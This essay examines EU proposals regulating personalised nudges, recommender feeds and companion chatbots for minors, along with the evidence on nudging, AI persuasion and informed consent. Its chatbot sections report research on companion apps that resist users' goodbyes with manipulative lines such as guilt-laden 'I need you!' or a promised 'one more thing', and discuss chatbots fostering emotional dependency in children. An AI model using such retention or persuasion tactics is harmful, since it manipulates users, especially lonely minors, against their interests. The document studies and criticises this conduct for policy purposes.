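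According to Rijo, Article 10 prohibits recommendation systems from exploiting a minor's vulnerability or attention. The systems must give the greatest weight to preferences the user has stated, and must not use personal data from outside the service. Recommendations based on implicit engagement signals must be off by default. When a company evaluates its system, it must also measure quality, safety and effects on mental health.

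In the formula for choosing a prompt, the proposal would change both *x*, the information about the child, and *Y*, the result that counts as success. Suppose the boy chooses football and comedy as his interests but always watches videos of street fights to the end. By default, the platform could use his choices but not his viewing time, so the fight videos would no longer crowd out the football. The company would also have to consider his wellbeing, though Rijo does not suggest that it must stop counting minutes.

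This would not end personalisation. A boy's chosen interests are still data about him, and the platform could use them to give him a different feed from his classmate's. "Off by default" is also weaker than the ban the Parliament requested, since it implies that a 16-year-old could turn the engagement-based feed back on.

Following stated preferences can also cause harm. A girl who selects "weight loss" has given an explicit signal, and a system that follows it could fill her feed with diets. The proposal tries to address this by also barring platforms from suggesting content that puts minors' privacy, safety or security at risk, including when the risk comes from repetition. For example, a platform might be allowed to suggest one dieting video but not thirty in a row.

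### Who has to prove what

The current ban on profiled adverts applies only if a platform is reasonably certain that a user is a minor. The KIDS Act would reverse this. According to Galissaire, its design rules would apply to everyone until an age check had shown that the user was an adult. A false date of birth would no longer be enough to give the girl on the bus an adult's feed. Many adults would also have to go through checks. Meineck (2026) reports in *EU-Datenschutzbehörde warnt vor Alterskontrollen* that the EU's data protection supervisor considers this excessive.

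The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, describes a similar shift in the burden of proof for safety. Rijo quotes the press release announcing the proposal: "it is for platforms to show they are safe by design." Large platforms would have to file audited compliance plans within 30 days. The strict view still needs auditors, because parents cannot see whether a platform has stopped using their son's viewing time. But the auditors' task would be easier. They could check code and logs to see whether a signal feeds into a recommendation, whereas Ganapini and Panai's auditor has to decide whether a nudge is in a child's best interests.

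### Chatbots and emotional dependency

The KIDS Act would also cover chatbots, which mostly fall outside the DSA's rules for platforms. According to Wery, it defines two kinds. An AI companion has a lasting, personalised interaction with a user that simulates or facilitates a social or emotional relationship. A general conversational chatbot can talk with people and help them in many areas, so an educational app with one specialised function is excluded. Article 14 imposes the same duties on both kinds, so the distinction matters little in practice.

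Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, explains that under the EU's proposed Kids Act, a chatbot inside a social network, video platform or game must not start automatically or occupy a prominent place. The service must not encourage minors to use it and must make it easy to opt out. A 14-year-old could still choose to use one, or download a separate chatbot app. The rule is therefore narrower than switching off chatbots for minors, which is how Stanciuc (2026) summarises the proposal in *EU proposes Kids Act banning social media for under-13s*.

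Chatbot providers would have to avoid features that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". They would also have to assess the risks before launch, and all but the smallest firms would have to keep monitoring them afterwards. Roeingh imagines a companion chatbot that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, says it missed the child and promises always to be there. No single message looks harmful, but over several months the child may come to rely on the chatbot rather than on friends.

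It is hard to tell when this has happened. A companion is useful partly because it can comfort a lonely teenager, and a teenager may return to it often without coming to harm. Roeingh suggests that the grey area begins when the chatbot acts upset at a goodbye, presents itself as irreplaceable or draws the child away from other people. A tester can look for these signs in conversations without diagnosing a child, but they are less useful for assessing a chatbot that agrees with everything a 13-year-old writes and is always available.

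Article 14 would also, by default, stop a chatbot from using information from a minor's earlier conversations, except where safety requires it, for instance if the child has mentioned suicide. The 14-year-old who told her chatbot about a quarrel could still discuss it that evening, but the chatbot could not open the next day's conversation by asking about her friend. This would remove one of the most revealing sources of data for personalised nudges, and a provider could comply without having to decide where attachment becomes dependency.

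However, it would leave another part of the loop in place. Roeingh notes that Article 14 does not expressly cover how companies train their models, although training can make a chatbot warm and agreeable. A chatbot with no memory of the girl could still have learned from millions of other conversations that a question after "goodnight" keeps people talking. It is unclear whether that would break the rule on emotional dependency. A rule aimed only at profiling would not cover it, because the nudge would not use a profile of her.

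### The Digital Fairness Act

The Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission proposed on 11 November 2026, would extend some of these protections to businesses that are not online platforms. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains the most relevant articles:

- Article 10 would prohibit online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. The DSA has a similar rule, but only for online platforms and with exceptions for practices that other laws cover. The new rule would apply to any trader with an online interface, including a game with confusing purchase buttons.
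- Article 12 would prohibit adverts based on profiling if the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor. It would also prohibit them for people of any age if they use especially sensitive data, such as health data.
- Article 13 would prohibit personalised prices based on profiling if they are reasonably likely to harm someone the trader knows to be a minor or otherwise vulnerable.
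- Article 14 would require games to show what items priced in virtual currency cost in real money. In products aimed at minors or known to be used by them, virtual currencies would be off by default for minors until a parent approved them.

These articles restrict some nudges more strictly than others. A parent can lift the restriction on virtual currency but not the ban on profiled adverts. A personalised price is allowed unless it is likely to cause harm. A game could probably still offer a 15-year-old a personal discount on a costume, but raising prices for players it had identified as compulsive would probably break the rules.

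The Commission's impact assessment had preferred a broader ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities in general. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog points out that Article 12 does not include this ban. The omission matters most for people whose age the trader does not know. A 15-year-old who signed up as 19 gets little protection from a rule that depends on her real age. Under the broader ban, an advertiser who targeted her when she seemed to feel worthless would have broken the law whatever date of birth she had entered, and she would have kept that protection after she turned 18. The clause on sensitive data covers such targeting only if the law treats a guess about her mood as health data.

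In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) credits the Commission for proposing new prohibitions on manipulative design but complains that the proposal still leaves too much responsibility with users. She advises European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups. The Commission estimates that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including the value of lost time, which suggests how much users could lose if they have to protect themselves. Under the rule on virtual currency, for example, a father whose daughter keeps asking for coins must decide whether to approve them, and he may do so just to end the argument. Smith and de Villiers-Botha would instead object that his approval does not make the game's offers any better for her.

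### What counts as addictive?

According to Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, both proposals use the term "addictive design" in their binding articles, which no EU legislative text had done before. The definition therefore matters because a company could face large fines for a feature that falls under it. The Digital Fairness Act would let the Commission fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover in some cross-border cases.

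In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) examine five central aspects of the proposed Act, including its rules on addictive features. They find significant advances but say parts of the text need clarification or substantial improvement, and they question whether the proposal is coherent enough to protect consumers effectively.

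Ambrose's think tank rejects the category of addictive features. In a statement from ITIF (2026), Patrick Grady, its head of European tech, says that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder and that the Commission could cite no clinical evidence that these features cause addiction. He adds that if a feature is addictive because it leads to "compulsive" or "excessive" use, books and television could count as addictive too.

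The medical objection is an argument against the word "addiction" more than against the rules. If reminders keep a 13-year-old awake until midnight on school nights, that is a reason to limit them even if no doctor would diagnose an addiction. The comparison with books is a stronger objection. A personalised feed differs from a novel because it changes in response to a reader who is about to stop. But autoplay, which is also on the KIDS Act's list, can work the same way for everyone, so the dangers of profiling alone can't justify the whole list.

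Someone also has to decide how much use is excessive. For 13- and 14-year-olds, the KIDS Act effectively sets the limit at an hour a day. From age 15 there is no such limit, so a company would have to judge when a 16-year-old's scrolling is excessive, and defend that judgment if a regulator disagreed.

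## Does tailoring make influence stronger, and are young people easier to influence?

All three views depend on the assumption that a profile gives a company real influence over a teenager. That assumption combines three separate claims: nudges change behaviour, tailored nudges change it more, and minors respond more than adults do. People often cite evidence for one of these claims as if it supported the others.

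A hypothetical trial shows the difference. A video app randomly sends some users no alert, some a standard alert and some an alert based on their profile. It then records who opens the app that evening.

| Users | No alert | Standard alert | Tailored alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 20% | 24% | 26% |
| Teenagers | 40% | 44% | 47% |

The standard alert adds four percentage points in both groups. Tailoring adds two more among adults and three more among teenagers. Without an alert, the teenagers open the app twice as often as the adults, which shows that they like the app, but not that alerts influence them more. Only the one-point gap in the effect of tailoring suggests that teenagers are easier to influence. The table does not show whether opening the app left anyone worse off.

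### Do nudges work?

*The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021) pooled more than 200 studies with about 2.1 million participants, including adults, children and adolescents. After a correction to the published paper, the average effect was *d* = 0.43. This means that people who got a nudge differed from people who did not by an average of 0.43 standard deviations, a measure of how much individuals vary. If teenagers' evening use of an app had a standard deviation of 60 minutes, an effect of this size would be about 26 minutes.

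Journals are more likely to publish studies of nudges that worked, so an average of published studies tends to be too high. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the same data with a method that combines several models of how unfavourable results go missing. Their estimate was 0.04, or about two minutes in the example. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, used another correction and got an average of almost exactly zero.

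Across all the studies, the data fitted an average effect of zero about as well as a real effect, so they neither established an effect nor ruled one out. When Maier and colleagues used only the most precise result from each study, the estimate rose to 0.11 and the evidence weakly favoured an effect. The results also differed by type of nudge. For changes to how options are arranged, including defaults, the corrected estimate was 0.12 and the evidence was inconclusive. For help with carrying out an intention, which includes reminders, the corrected estimate was 0.01, and the data were about nine times as likely if the true average was zero as if it was not.

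These findings may not reassure parents about app notifications, which are a kind of reminder. Most of the studies were about food, health, money, the environment and helping others, where a nudge has to get people to do something they may find a chore. An app usually offers something its users already enjoy. According to *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a 2026 article on emotion and self-regulation, how susceptible a person is to a nudge depends on whether they already wanted the option it favours. If so, a boy who ignores every reminder to eat vegetables may still respond to a reminder to watch football.

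Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects to the near-zero averages on other grounds. The corrected models assume that the true effects of nudges follow a symmetrical bell curve. In Maier and colleagues' model, that curve has an average of 0.04 and a standard deviation of about 0.3, so roughly 45% of nudges would backfire. Yet 91% of the published estimates are positive, which fits the model only if researchers left a great many failures unpublished. They may have done so, but the data would look much the same if most nudges did very little, a few did a lot and hardly any backfired.

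Even assuming that effects follow a bell curve, nudges that work in the intended direction have an average effect of 0.26, so the average for all nudges is a poor guide to any particular one. One extreme result, an effect of 3.08, came from a cafeteria that served larger portions on some days. Many diners had cleared their plates and so had identical scores, which shrank the standard deviation and inflated *d*. Measured by calories over the whole meal, the effect was about 0.80. In *Meaningless Means #2*, Uri, Joe and Leif (2022) make a similar complaint about another analysis, which put the average effect of nudges in academic publications at 8.7%. They argue that such averages combine invalid tests with results that aren't meaningfully comparable.

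Later work has not identified which nudges work. Stehlík (2025), in *Signal vs. Noise*, summarises an analysis that pooled 14 earlier meta-analyses, covering more than 1,600 studies and about 30 million people. Its small positive average effect also became indistinguishable from zero after correction for publication bias. The researchers found no reliable way to predict where nudges succeed, and most of the meta-analyses were of low quality.

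An average effect near zero matters less to a company than to a government choosing one letter to send to every household, because a company with millions of users can send ten versions and keep the best. Suppose it drew ten nudges at random from the bell curve in Maier and colleagues' model and could tell which was strongest. That nudge's expected effect would be about 0.5, higher than the average that Mertens and colleagues originally reported. The figure is only an illustration, because the curve covers everything from canteens to pensions. But it shows why an average near zero is little comfort when software picks the nudge, since the strongest nudge's effect depends mostly on how much nudges differ.

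### Does personal data make an argument more persuasive?

The results of experiments on AI persuasion seem to conflict. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 people in the United States hold short online debates with another person or OpenAI's language model GPT-4. Some of the opponents received facts about the participant, such as age, gender, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that participants agreed more with their opponent after the debate were 81% higher than when they debated a human without them.

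That figure was widely cited as proof of what personal data can do, but it compares GPT-4 using personal data with ordinary human debaters. Part of the difference may come from GPT-4 being a better debater. Without the data, GPT-4 had no statistically clear lead over humans, but this doesn't prove that the data made the difference, because the two estimates may be close even though only one is statistically clear. The estimate is also very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 26% to 161%. The study measured opinions straight after the debate, so it doesn't show whether the effect lasted.

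Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, isolated the effect of using personal data on persuasion. In three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, they used 19 language models to try to change people's minds on political issues, in conversations averaging nine minutes. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after. The researchers tried three ways of using personal data. They put participants' initial opinions and reasons into the models' instructions, trained models on conversations that included such data, and used a second model to pick the reply most likely to persuade each participant. For the last two, they also had nine facts about each participant, including age and party.

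Personalisation added 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64) compared with the same kind of AI without the data. No method of personalisation added more than one point. Conversations in which the AI was simply told to be as persuasive as possible moved people 8.34 points relative to a control group, so personalisation had a real effect, but one about a twentieth as large. Telling the model to pack in facts and evidence raised the effect of the conversation to 10.60 points.

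Sample size explains part of the disagreement. If opinions have a standard deviation of 20 points, a simple comparison of two groups after the conversation would need about 34,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.43 points. Adjusting for initial opinions would reduce that number, but Salvi and colleagues' experiment, which divided 900 participants among 12 conditions, could reliably detect only a much larger effect.

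The conversation itself may explain more of the persuasion than information collected beforehand. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same kind of model. If a woman tells a chatbot that she opposes a new tax because her shop is struggling, it can respond to that without prior information about her. The models in the "no data" condition could still tailor their arguments to whatever people typed. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore measured what advance information adds when a chatbot can already respond to what people say, and this may be less than it would add to an advert or a single alert.

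Between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to one model, GPT-4o, remained a month later. This is evidence that the effect of a conversation can last, but it does not show whether the effect of personalisation does.

Nine facts and an opinion about a policy are also much less than a companion chatbot may learn about a 14-year-old in six months. Knowing that she has fallen out with her best friend wouldn't help a chatbot much in an argument about taxes, but it can help it keep her talking. These experiments are good evidence against the idea that a few demographic facts let an AI talk adults into anything, but they don't show how much a long and intimate record could help an AI influence a child.

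### Choosing the prompt as well as the wording

Hackenburg and colleagues told the model which position to argue for, so personal data could only affect how it argued. A notification system can also use personal data to choose the subject. It can send a football fan a message about football instead of trying to persuade him to care about his classmates' stories. In the invented example with three messages, tailoring raised the open rate from 7% to 12% only because the three groups wanted different things.

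Field tests of prompts have given mixed results. Lee and colleagues found no measurable overall benefit from tailoring in the marketplace they studied, apparently because most buyers responded to all the messages in much the same way. Aampe's software did better at getting people to open the delivery app, and its 11-month trial lasted far longer than any persuasion experiment. But the software also chose the timing, frequency and channel of messages, so the trial can't show how much the profiles contributed. Both tests concerned shopping, so neither shows how teenagers would respond.

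Social media feeds are closer to what teenagers use. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess and colleagues (2023) studied 23,391 Facebook users and 21,373 Instagram users, all American adults. For three months around the 2020 election, they gave some users a chronological feed instead of the usual algorithmic one. This group spent substantially less time on the platforms, but their political knowledge and polarisation did not change significantly.

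The trial doesn't isolate the effect of profiling, since a chronological feed also stops favouring posts that are popular with everyone. A better test would compare a personalised feed with one that ranks the same posts by general popularity. Still, the trial and the persuasion experiments together suggest that tailoring is better at keeping people on an app than at changing what they think. Smith and de Villiers-Botha fear that hypernudges will shape children's values for decades. The trial doesn't support that fear, but it can't rule it out, because it measured only adults' political attitudes over three months.

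### Chatbots that resist a goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what companion chatbots do when a user tries to leave. In three sets of real chats, users said goodbye in 11% to 23% of conversations, and in more than half of the longest ones. A company that wants to keep people talking can use a goodbye as a signal that the user is about to leave.

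The researchers then tested six popular apps. In each of 200 conversations per app, they had GPT-4o play a human user for four exchanges, then sent a goodbye and recorded the reply. Replies were manipulative in 59% of cases on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. Flourish, a wellbeing app run by a public benefit corporation, gave no manipulative replies. The study's headline figure of 37% is the average for the other five apps. Because the user was simulated, this figure does not measure how often real teenagers receive such replies.

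De Freitas and colleagues tested the appeals on 1,161 American adults with an average age of 42. Each chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, sent a goodbye and received one of six replies at random. They could then leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 adults with an average age of 46 read an exchange that ended with one of these replies and rated, among other things, how likely they would be to stop using the app.

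| Chatbot's reply | Seconds spent after the goodbye | Messages sent after it | Likelihood of quitting the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Has "one more thing" to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complains that it got no answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| "I need you!" | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

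All five appeals kept people longer than the neutral farewell. The paper's headline figure is an increase of up to 14 times, but only the number of messages rose by nearly that much. The best appeal kept people for an extra 82 seconds. That is a large effect for one sentence, though the baseline with the neutral farewell was very low. A third experiment, with 1,160 adults, found a similar effect for the "one more thing" reply, and it made no difference whether people had chatted for five or fifteen minutes beforehand.

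The promise of "one more thing" kept people in the conversation out of curiosity rather than enjoyment, and several of the other replies kept them there by making them angry. In about three-quarters of the 250 conversations that continued after an appeal, the person said again that they wanted to leave. Many were polite about it, and one offered to come back after eight that evening. A company that counts messages would record all of these, including "You can't stop me", as engagement.

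The table also shows that the most effective tactic, the promise of "one more thing", made people no more inclined to quit the app than the neutral farewell did. The clingy and coercive replies did make them more inclined to quit. A company that tested all five appeals and tracked cancellations would therefore probably choose the promise of "one more thing".

This is strong evidence that a well-timed sentence can delay an adult's exit by a minute or two. But everyone in a given group received the same words, so the study did not test whether tailoring them to a person's profile makes them more effective. It included no minors and did not follow people for long enough to see whether they came back more often or felt worse.

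A lonely 13-year-old might be much more affected, perhaps because she half believes the chatbot is hurt. De Freitas and colleagues found no sign that guilt kept adults talking, but they point out that guilt usually needs a closer relationship than a single chat can create. A teenager who has seen the trick many times, though, may just dismiss it. Only an experiment with teenagers could show which reaction is more common.

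### Are minors easier to influence than adults?

Mertens and colleagues compared studies of adults with studies of children and adolescents and found no significant difference in how well nudges worked. This counts against the claim that children can hardly ever overcome a nudge, but it is weak evidence because different studies tested different nudges. If the nudges in the children's studies were weaker, the average effects could match even if children were more susceptible. Publication bias also affects both averages.

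Giving the same nudge to children and adults would be a good way to test whether young people are easier to influence, but researchers have seldom done this. In *A cautionary tale*, a review of dark patterns and children, Oliveira (2026) notes that studies of children rarely include adults, so it is hard to tell which effects of manipulative design are specific to an age group. She thinks dark patterns exploit features of thinking that everyone shares, but that children are more vulnerable because they are still developing and depend on others.

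In *The Power of the Like in Adolescence*, Sherman and colleagues (2016) showed Instagram-style photos to 32 teenagers aged 13 to 18 while scanning their brains. The researchers had set the number of likes displayed on each photo, and the teenagers were more likely to like photos that seemed popular. This shows that a visible like count can influence teenagers within a single session, but the study had no adult group, so it can't show whether teenagers are more easily influenced than adults.

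Developmental psychology offers better comparisons, though they come from outside social media. *Peer Influence on Risk Taking, Risk Preference, and Risky Decision Making in Adolescence and Adulthood* (Gardner and Steinberg, 2005) tested 306 people aged 13 to 16, 18 to 22, and 24 and over. Participants made risky decisions, for instance in a driving game, either alone or with two people their own age. They took more risks in company, and the effect was stronger in the two younger groups than in the oldest. An alert saying "Your friends are chatting now" plausibly exploits the same sensitivity, but a friend in the room is a far stronger presence than a notification. The 18- to 22-year-olds were also susceptible, which weakens the case for a rule that stops at 18.

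Susceptibility may also depend on the nudge. A 15-year-old may care more than her father about a streak she shares with friends, and less about a discount that is due to expire. The claim that young people are easier to influence is therefore better supported for prompts that use their friends than for personalised nudging in general. The experiments by Hackenburg, Guess, De Freitas and their colleagues on conversational persuasion, personalised feeds and chatbot goodbyes all tested adults. Extrapolating their results to children may be sensible, but it needs a separate justification.

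The case for protecting minors does not depend entirely on whether they are easier to influence than adults. If a goodbye trick works just as well on a 42-year-old as on a 14-year-old, that is not a good reason to allow it for the 14-year-old. Oliveira suggests that rules designed for children could become a baseline for everyone, and evidence that adults are equally vulnerable would strengthen her argument.

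### From more use to harm

Most of these experiments measured clicks, time spent or opinions. An extra click is harmful only if it leads to something else, such as lost sleep, unwanted spending or a worse body image. To conclude that an alert harms children, a regulator needs evidence that it has effects like these, as well as evidence that it works.

The European Commission's *Child safety online*, a news article from June 2026, cites an EU-wide survey as confirmation that too much time on screens and social media markedly affects young people's mental and physical health. A survey can show that heavy users tend to feel worse, but not that the app is the reason, since unhappiness may itself lead a young person to scroll more.

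A month earlier, the Commission's own Joint Research Centre had published a more cautious review. Cabeza Martinez, Cortesi and Vlachos (2026) went through 4,188 records and selected 55 studies of adolescents and young adults, of which 41 followed people over time and 14 were experiments. They found no single link between social media use and worse mental health that holds for all young people. Results for time or frequency of use were mixed and often small, and changed with the researchers' statistical choices. In some settings, poor mental health may lead to more use, or the two may reinforce each other.

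The links were more consistent for problematic use, meaning use that a person struggles to control, and for harmful experiences online. The link with problematic use may be partly circular, because people who feel worse will score higher if the questionnaire counts distress as a sign of problematic use. The experiments were most informative about short-term effects, especially on how young people judge their own appearance. Findings on the fear of missing out depended more on the circumstances, and effects on wider symptoms were less consistent.

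These findings don't fully support either side of the argument about addictive design. ITIF accuses the Commission of confusing addiction with attention and engagement, and it is right that an evening of enthusiastic scrolling isn't evidence of addiction. But the review did find more consistent links with harm among young people whose use was out of control. Campaigners can overstate the case too. A report from the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom (2026) calls digital addiction an "emergent health crisis", although it describes much of the press coverage as anecdotal.

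Recommender systems do not cause all problematic internet use. Researchers quoted in The Irish Times' *Problematic internet use should be treated as a global health concern* (2026) consider such use very common, increasing and considerably harmful. But their category includes compulsive use of pornography and online shopping, as well as "cyberchondria", or anxious searching about one's health. A girl who spends the night looking up symptoms may have a serious problem even if notifications did not cause it.

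Cabeza Martinez and colleagues conclude that policies aimed only at cutting time online are likely to be imprecise. They point instead to loss of control, harmful experiences and specific risks such as comparison with others, pressure about appearance and disrupted sleep. By that standard, the one-hour limit in the proposed KIDS Act targets the measure with weaker evidence, since it treats an hour of football clips the same as an hour of dieting videos. The Commission's guidelines address disrupted sleep more directly by recommending that notifications stay off during a child's normal sleeping hours. A platform could test whether this gets teenagers more sleep by turning off overnight notifications for a random half of them and surveying both groups the next morning.

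## Do notices and consent give children and parents a real choice?

Even if a trial showed that overnight alerts reduced teenagers' sleep, supporters of informed choice could reply that families should decide whether the alerts are worth the lost sleep. To decide, families have to know what they are agreeing to when they turn the alerts on.

### Agreeing before the nudge exists

A 14-year-old girl using the invented app with three notifications turns on personalised alerts in September, when she mostly checks the app between lessons to see what her friends are doing. In November she falls out with them and starts coming online late in the evening. The software now predicts that she is most likely to open "Quiet evening? See who's still up", and sends it. The company could not have told her in September that it would send this notification, because the choice depended on what she did in November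 and on what the software had learned from other users by then. She therefore consented before most of the data about her, *x* in the earlier formula, existed.

The girl agreed to let the company choose alerts based on her activity, but that covers both a football clip and an appeal to loneliness, and she might happily accept the first and refuse the second. The company could argue that it did what she agreed to, because consent has to be specific about how it uses her data, not about every result. People often agree to things without knowing the details. A newspaper subscriber doesn't know tomorrow's headlines, and a patient who starts physiotherapy doesn't know every exercise. But the girl lacks the protections they have. The newspaper doesn't pick its headlines by studying that one subscriber, and the physiotherapist has a duty to act in the patient's interest.

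The app could ask her again before each alert, which would make her consent as specific as possible. But at five alerts a day, she would get 1,825 requests a year and would soon stop reading them.

### What three honest notices would leave out

The company could inform her in at least three ways without saying anything false:

| Notice | Example | What she learns | What she doesn't learn |
|---|---|---|---|
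| A general statement when she signs up | "We use your activity to choose your notifications and when to send them." | The app profiles her | What it will infer and which alerts will follow |
| A list of possible messages | The three texts, printed in the settings | Everything the app might send | Which message she will get, when and why |
| A reason with each alert | "You're seeing this because you often use the app late in the evening." | One fact behind this alert | What the app counts as success, and why this message beat the others |

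The general statement is so vague that it stays true for every user on every day. The company could improve it by adding its own objective, which it does know in September. If the statement included "We send the message you are most likely to open", the girl would learn that nobody is choosing alerts for her benefit.

A company can list every message it might send if there are only three. But software that combines eight greetings, 20 topics and five tones, and can send an alert at any of 24 hours, has 19,200 possible combinations. If a language model writes the text, no list can be complete. The company could instead list what it will never do, such as mention being alone or send anything after nine in the evening. It can still keep a promise made in September in November, whatever the software has learned since. The girl would still have to trust the company to check thousands of generated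 messages against that promise.

The reason attached to each alert is the most specific of the three, but it arrives with the alert, so it can help her decide only about the next one. It is also hard to write. In *The effect of nudges on autonomy in hypothetical and real life settings*, researchers told participants what a nudge was, what it aimed to do and how it worked, and that people are usually unaware of such techniques. A similar explanation of "Quiet evening?" might read: "People who use the app as you do open this message more often than our others. It appeals to people who feel lonely. We count it as a success if you open it." Few parents would want their 14-year-old to read that at ten at night, and she might not want them to read it.

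The company may not even know why its model picked the alert. If the model stores the girl's history as a list of numbers, an explanation such as "you often use the app late in the evening" may be only a plausible guess. There may also be several true reasons, and if software shows whichever one leads to the most opens, the explanation becomes another nudge. A "sponsored" label on a video is similarly incomplete, since it shows that somebody paid but not why the girl is seeing it.

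### What children understand about their data

Revealing Reality's *Children's Data Lives* (2025) is the second round of a study, commissioned by the UK's ICO, that returns to a group of children every year. Researchers interviewed 30 children aged 8 to 17 and examined the apps they used. They chose the children to cover a wide range of families, so the results show how children think but not how common each view is.

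Most of the children understood that what they watched and liked shaped their feeds. A 16-year-old explained that if you watch a three-minute video to the end, TikTok will infer that you're interested and show you more like it to keep you on the app. An 11-year-old had worked out that if you watch something often, you get more of it. But they didn't connect their feeds with anything they had agreed to. They knew terms like "cookies" and "privacy policy", and clicked "accept" so they could get to the game. One 11-year-old said of the terms and conditions, "it would probably take me two hours to read the whole thing".

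The children were also worst at explaining why they were shown the content they least wanted. Several teenage boys had seen violent or sexual videos and were unsure why, and some of the children thought the platform's moderation had changed or broken down. A boy who can explain why he is shown football but not car crashes doesn't know enough to judge what he would gain by turning profiling off.

Children found AI even harder to understand. In the third round of Revealing Reality's *Children's Data Lives*, with interviews between October 2025 and January 2026, almost all of the 30 children used AI in some way, but none could explain precisely how AI platforms collect and use information. One 12-year-old was shrewd about OpenAI's motives, saying that it wanted as many people as possible "hooked" so that it could make money. Yet he had ChatGPT's "Improve the model for everyone" setting switched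 on, as it is by default, and thought it used mistakes to improve the software in general. Despite the setting's short, plain-English name, he didn't realise that it covered his own conversations.

A few of the children took personal or emotional problems to a chatbot, and some had noticed that they got better answers when they shared more. This gave them a good reason to disclose things, but they had little idea what might happen to the information.

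Teenagers may also overlook losses of privacy because nothing visible happens. For *My Mother Told Me These Things are Always Fake*, Sánchez Chamorro, Lallemand and Gray (2024) interviewed six teenagers aged 15 to 17 in Madrid, whom they met through an organisation that works with people at risk of social exclusion. When first asked about bad experiences online, without being shown any examples, the teenagers talked about wasted time, lost money and comparing themselves with others, but did not explicitly mention harm to their privacy. They recognised that this had happened to them too only when the researchers showed them manipulative designs. One game gave extra lives in return for friends' email addresses, and all the teenagers who had played it had handed some over.

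The researchers found that these teenagers would do almost anything to avoid spending money, would sometimes give up time, and nearly always gave up privacy when they were unaware of the risks. Six people can't represent Spanish teenagers, let alone all teenagers. But this order of priorities makes sense, because a girl who spends €15 on a costume for her character can see that the money has gone, while she can't see a company's guess about her mood.

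In the UK, children start to give consent for themselves at 13, the age researchers know least about. *Mental Models of Dark Patterns* (Morrison, Sengul and colleagues, 2021) found very little research on 11- to 14-year-olds, partly because strict ethical rules lead researchers to study those aged 16 and over or to ask parents and teachers instead.

### What parents know

Ideally, a parent who consents for a child would know that the child uses the service, what the service infers about them and how it uses those inferences to nudge the child. A French survey suggests that many parents do not know even the first of these. In June 2026, the polling company YouGov questioned 970 people aged 11 to 17 and 1,138 parents of children in that age range for interface, a think tank. *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) reports that 40% of 11- and 12-year-olds said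 they used general-purpose generative AI at least weekly, compared with 26% by parents' estimates.

If both groups are representative and the children answered accurately, then 40 in every 100 children of that age use AI weekly and parents know about at most 26 of them, so at least 14 of the 40, or about a third, have parents who don't know. Some children may have exaggerated, and parents may have a different idea of what counts as AI. But a parent who doesn't know that their child uses AI could hardly have made an informed choice about it.

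Parents' ignorance matters more when children use AI in intimate ways. Among the 11- and 12-year-olds who used generative AI, 14% said they confided in it. In the same age group, 16% regularly used AI companions, although most of these services don't allow children under 13. Galissaire also reports that 42% of parents got no support in helping their children with generative AI, and only 32% felt sufficiently supported. She notes that the proposed EU KIDS Act relies on parental tools to control children's access to chatbots, and argues that the main responsibility should lie with the companies.

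British parents talk to their children more readily about screen time than about online privacy. According to the ICO (2026), 90% had discussed screen time with their children in the past month, while 21% had never discussed online privacy with them. The ICO also found that 46% did not feel confident protecting their children's privacy online. In the ICO's *One click too many* (2026), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney says this is partly because nobody has ever shown many families how to talk about online privacy.

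The EU-wide survey in Common Sense Media's *What Kids and Families Think About AI Across the EU 2026* (2026) found that only 17% of parents said they knew much about AI safety features, while 77% supported strong regulation. Many parents apparently want regulators to do at least part of the work of protecting children.

A parent who doesn't understand a recommender system can still protect a child from it by refusing consent. That veto may be all that some supporters of parental choice want, but parents can use it only if the service asks for their consent.

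### False ages and parental controls

A child who gives a false age can keep the service from asking for a parent's consent. BMG Research's *Children's circumvention behaviours online* (2026), a survey of 2,299 people aged 11 to 17 for the UK government, found that 39% had got round an age check at least once. The figure was 28% among 11- and 12-year-olds. Most of these checks were probably simple ones, such as ticking a box, rather than face scans or identity documents. Children who had pretended to be old enough most often gave a false date of birth.

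Services sometimes make it very easy to get around age limits. When Revealing Reality tried to open a ChatGPT account with an age under 13, an error message appeared, but pressing "cancel" and changing the year was enough to get in. Parents can help too, as when one mother in the study raised the age on her ten-year-old's iPad so that the girl could use an app that pays people to test games and fill in surveys.

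A false age can affect a child for years. Suppose a ten-year-old in London claims to be 13. The service treats her as old enough to consent for herself, so it never contacts her parents. When she is 15, the service treats her as 18 and may drop whatever protection it gives to minors. By then she has forgotten the date she typed in, and her parents may never have known about it.

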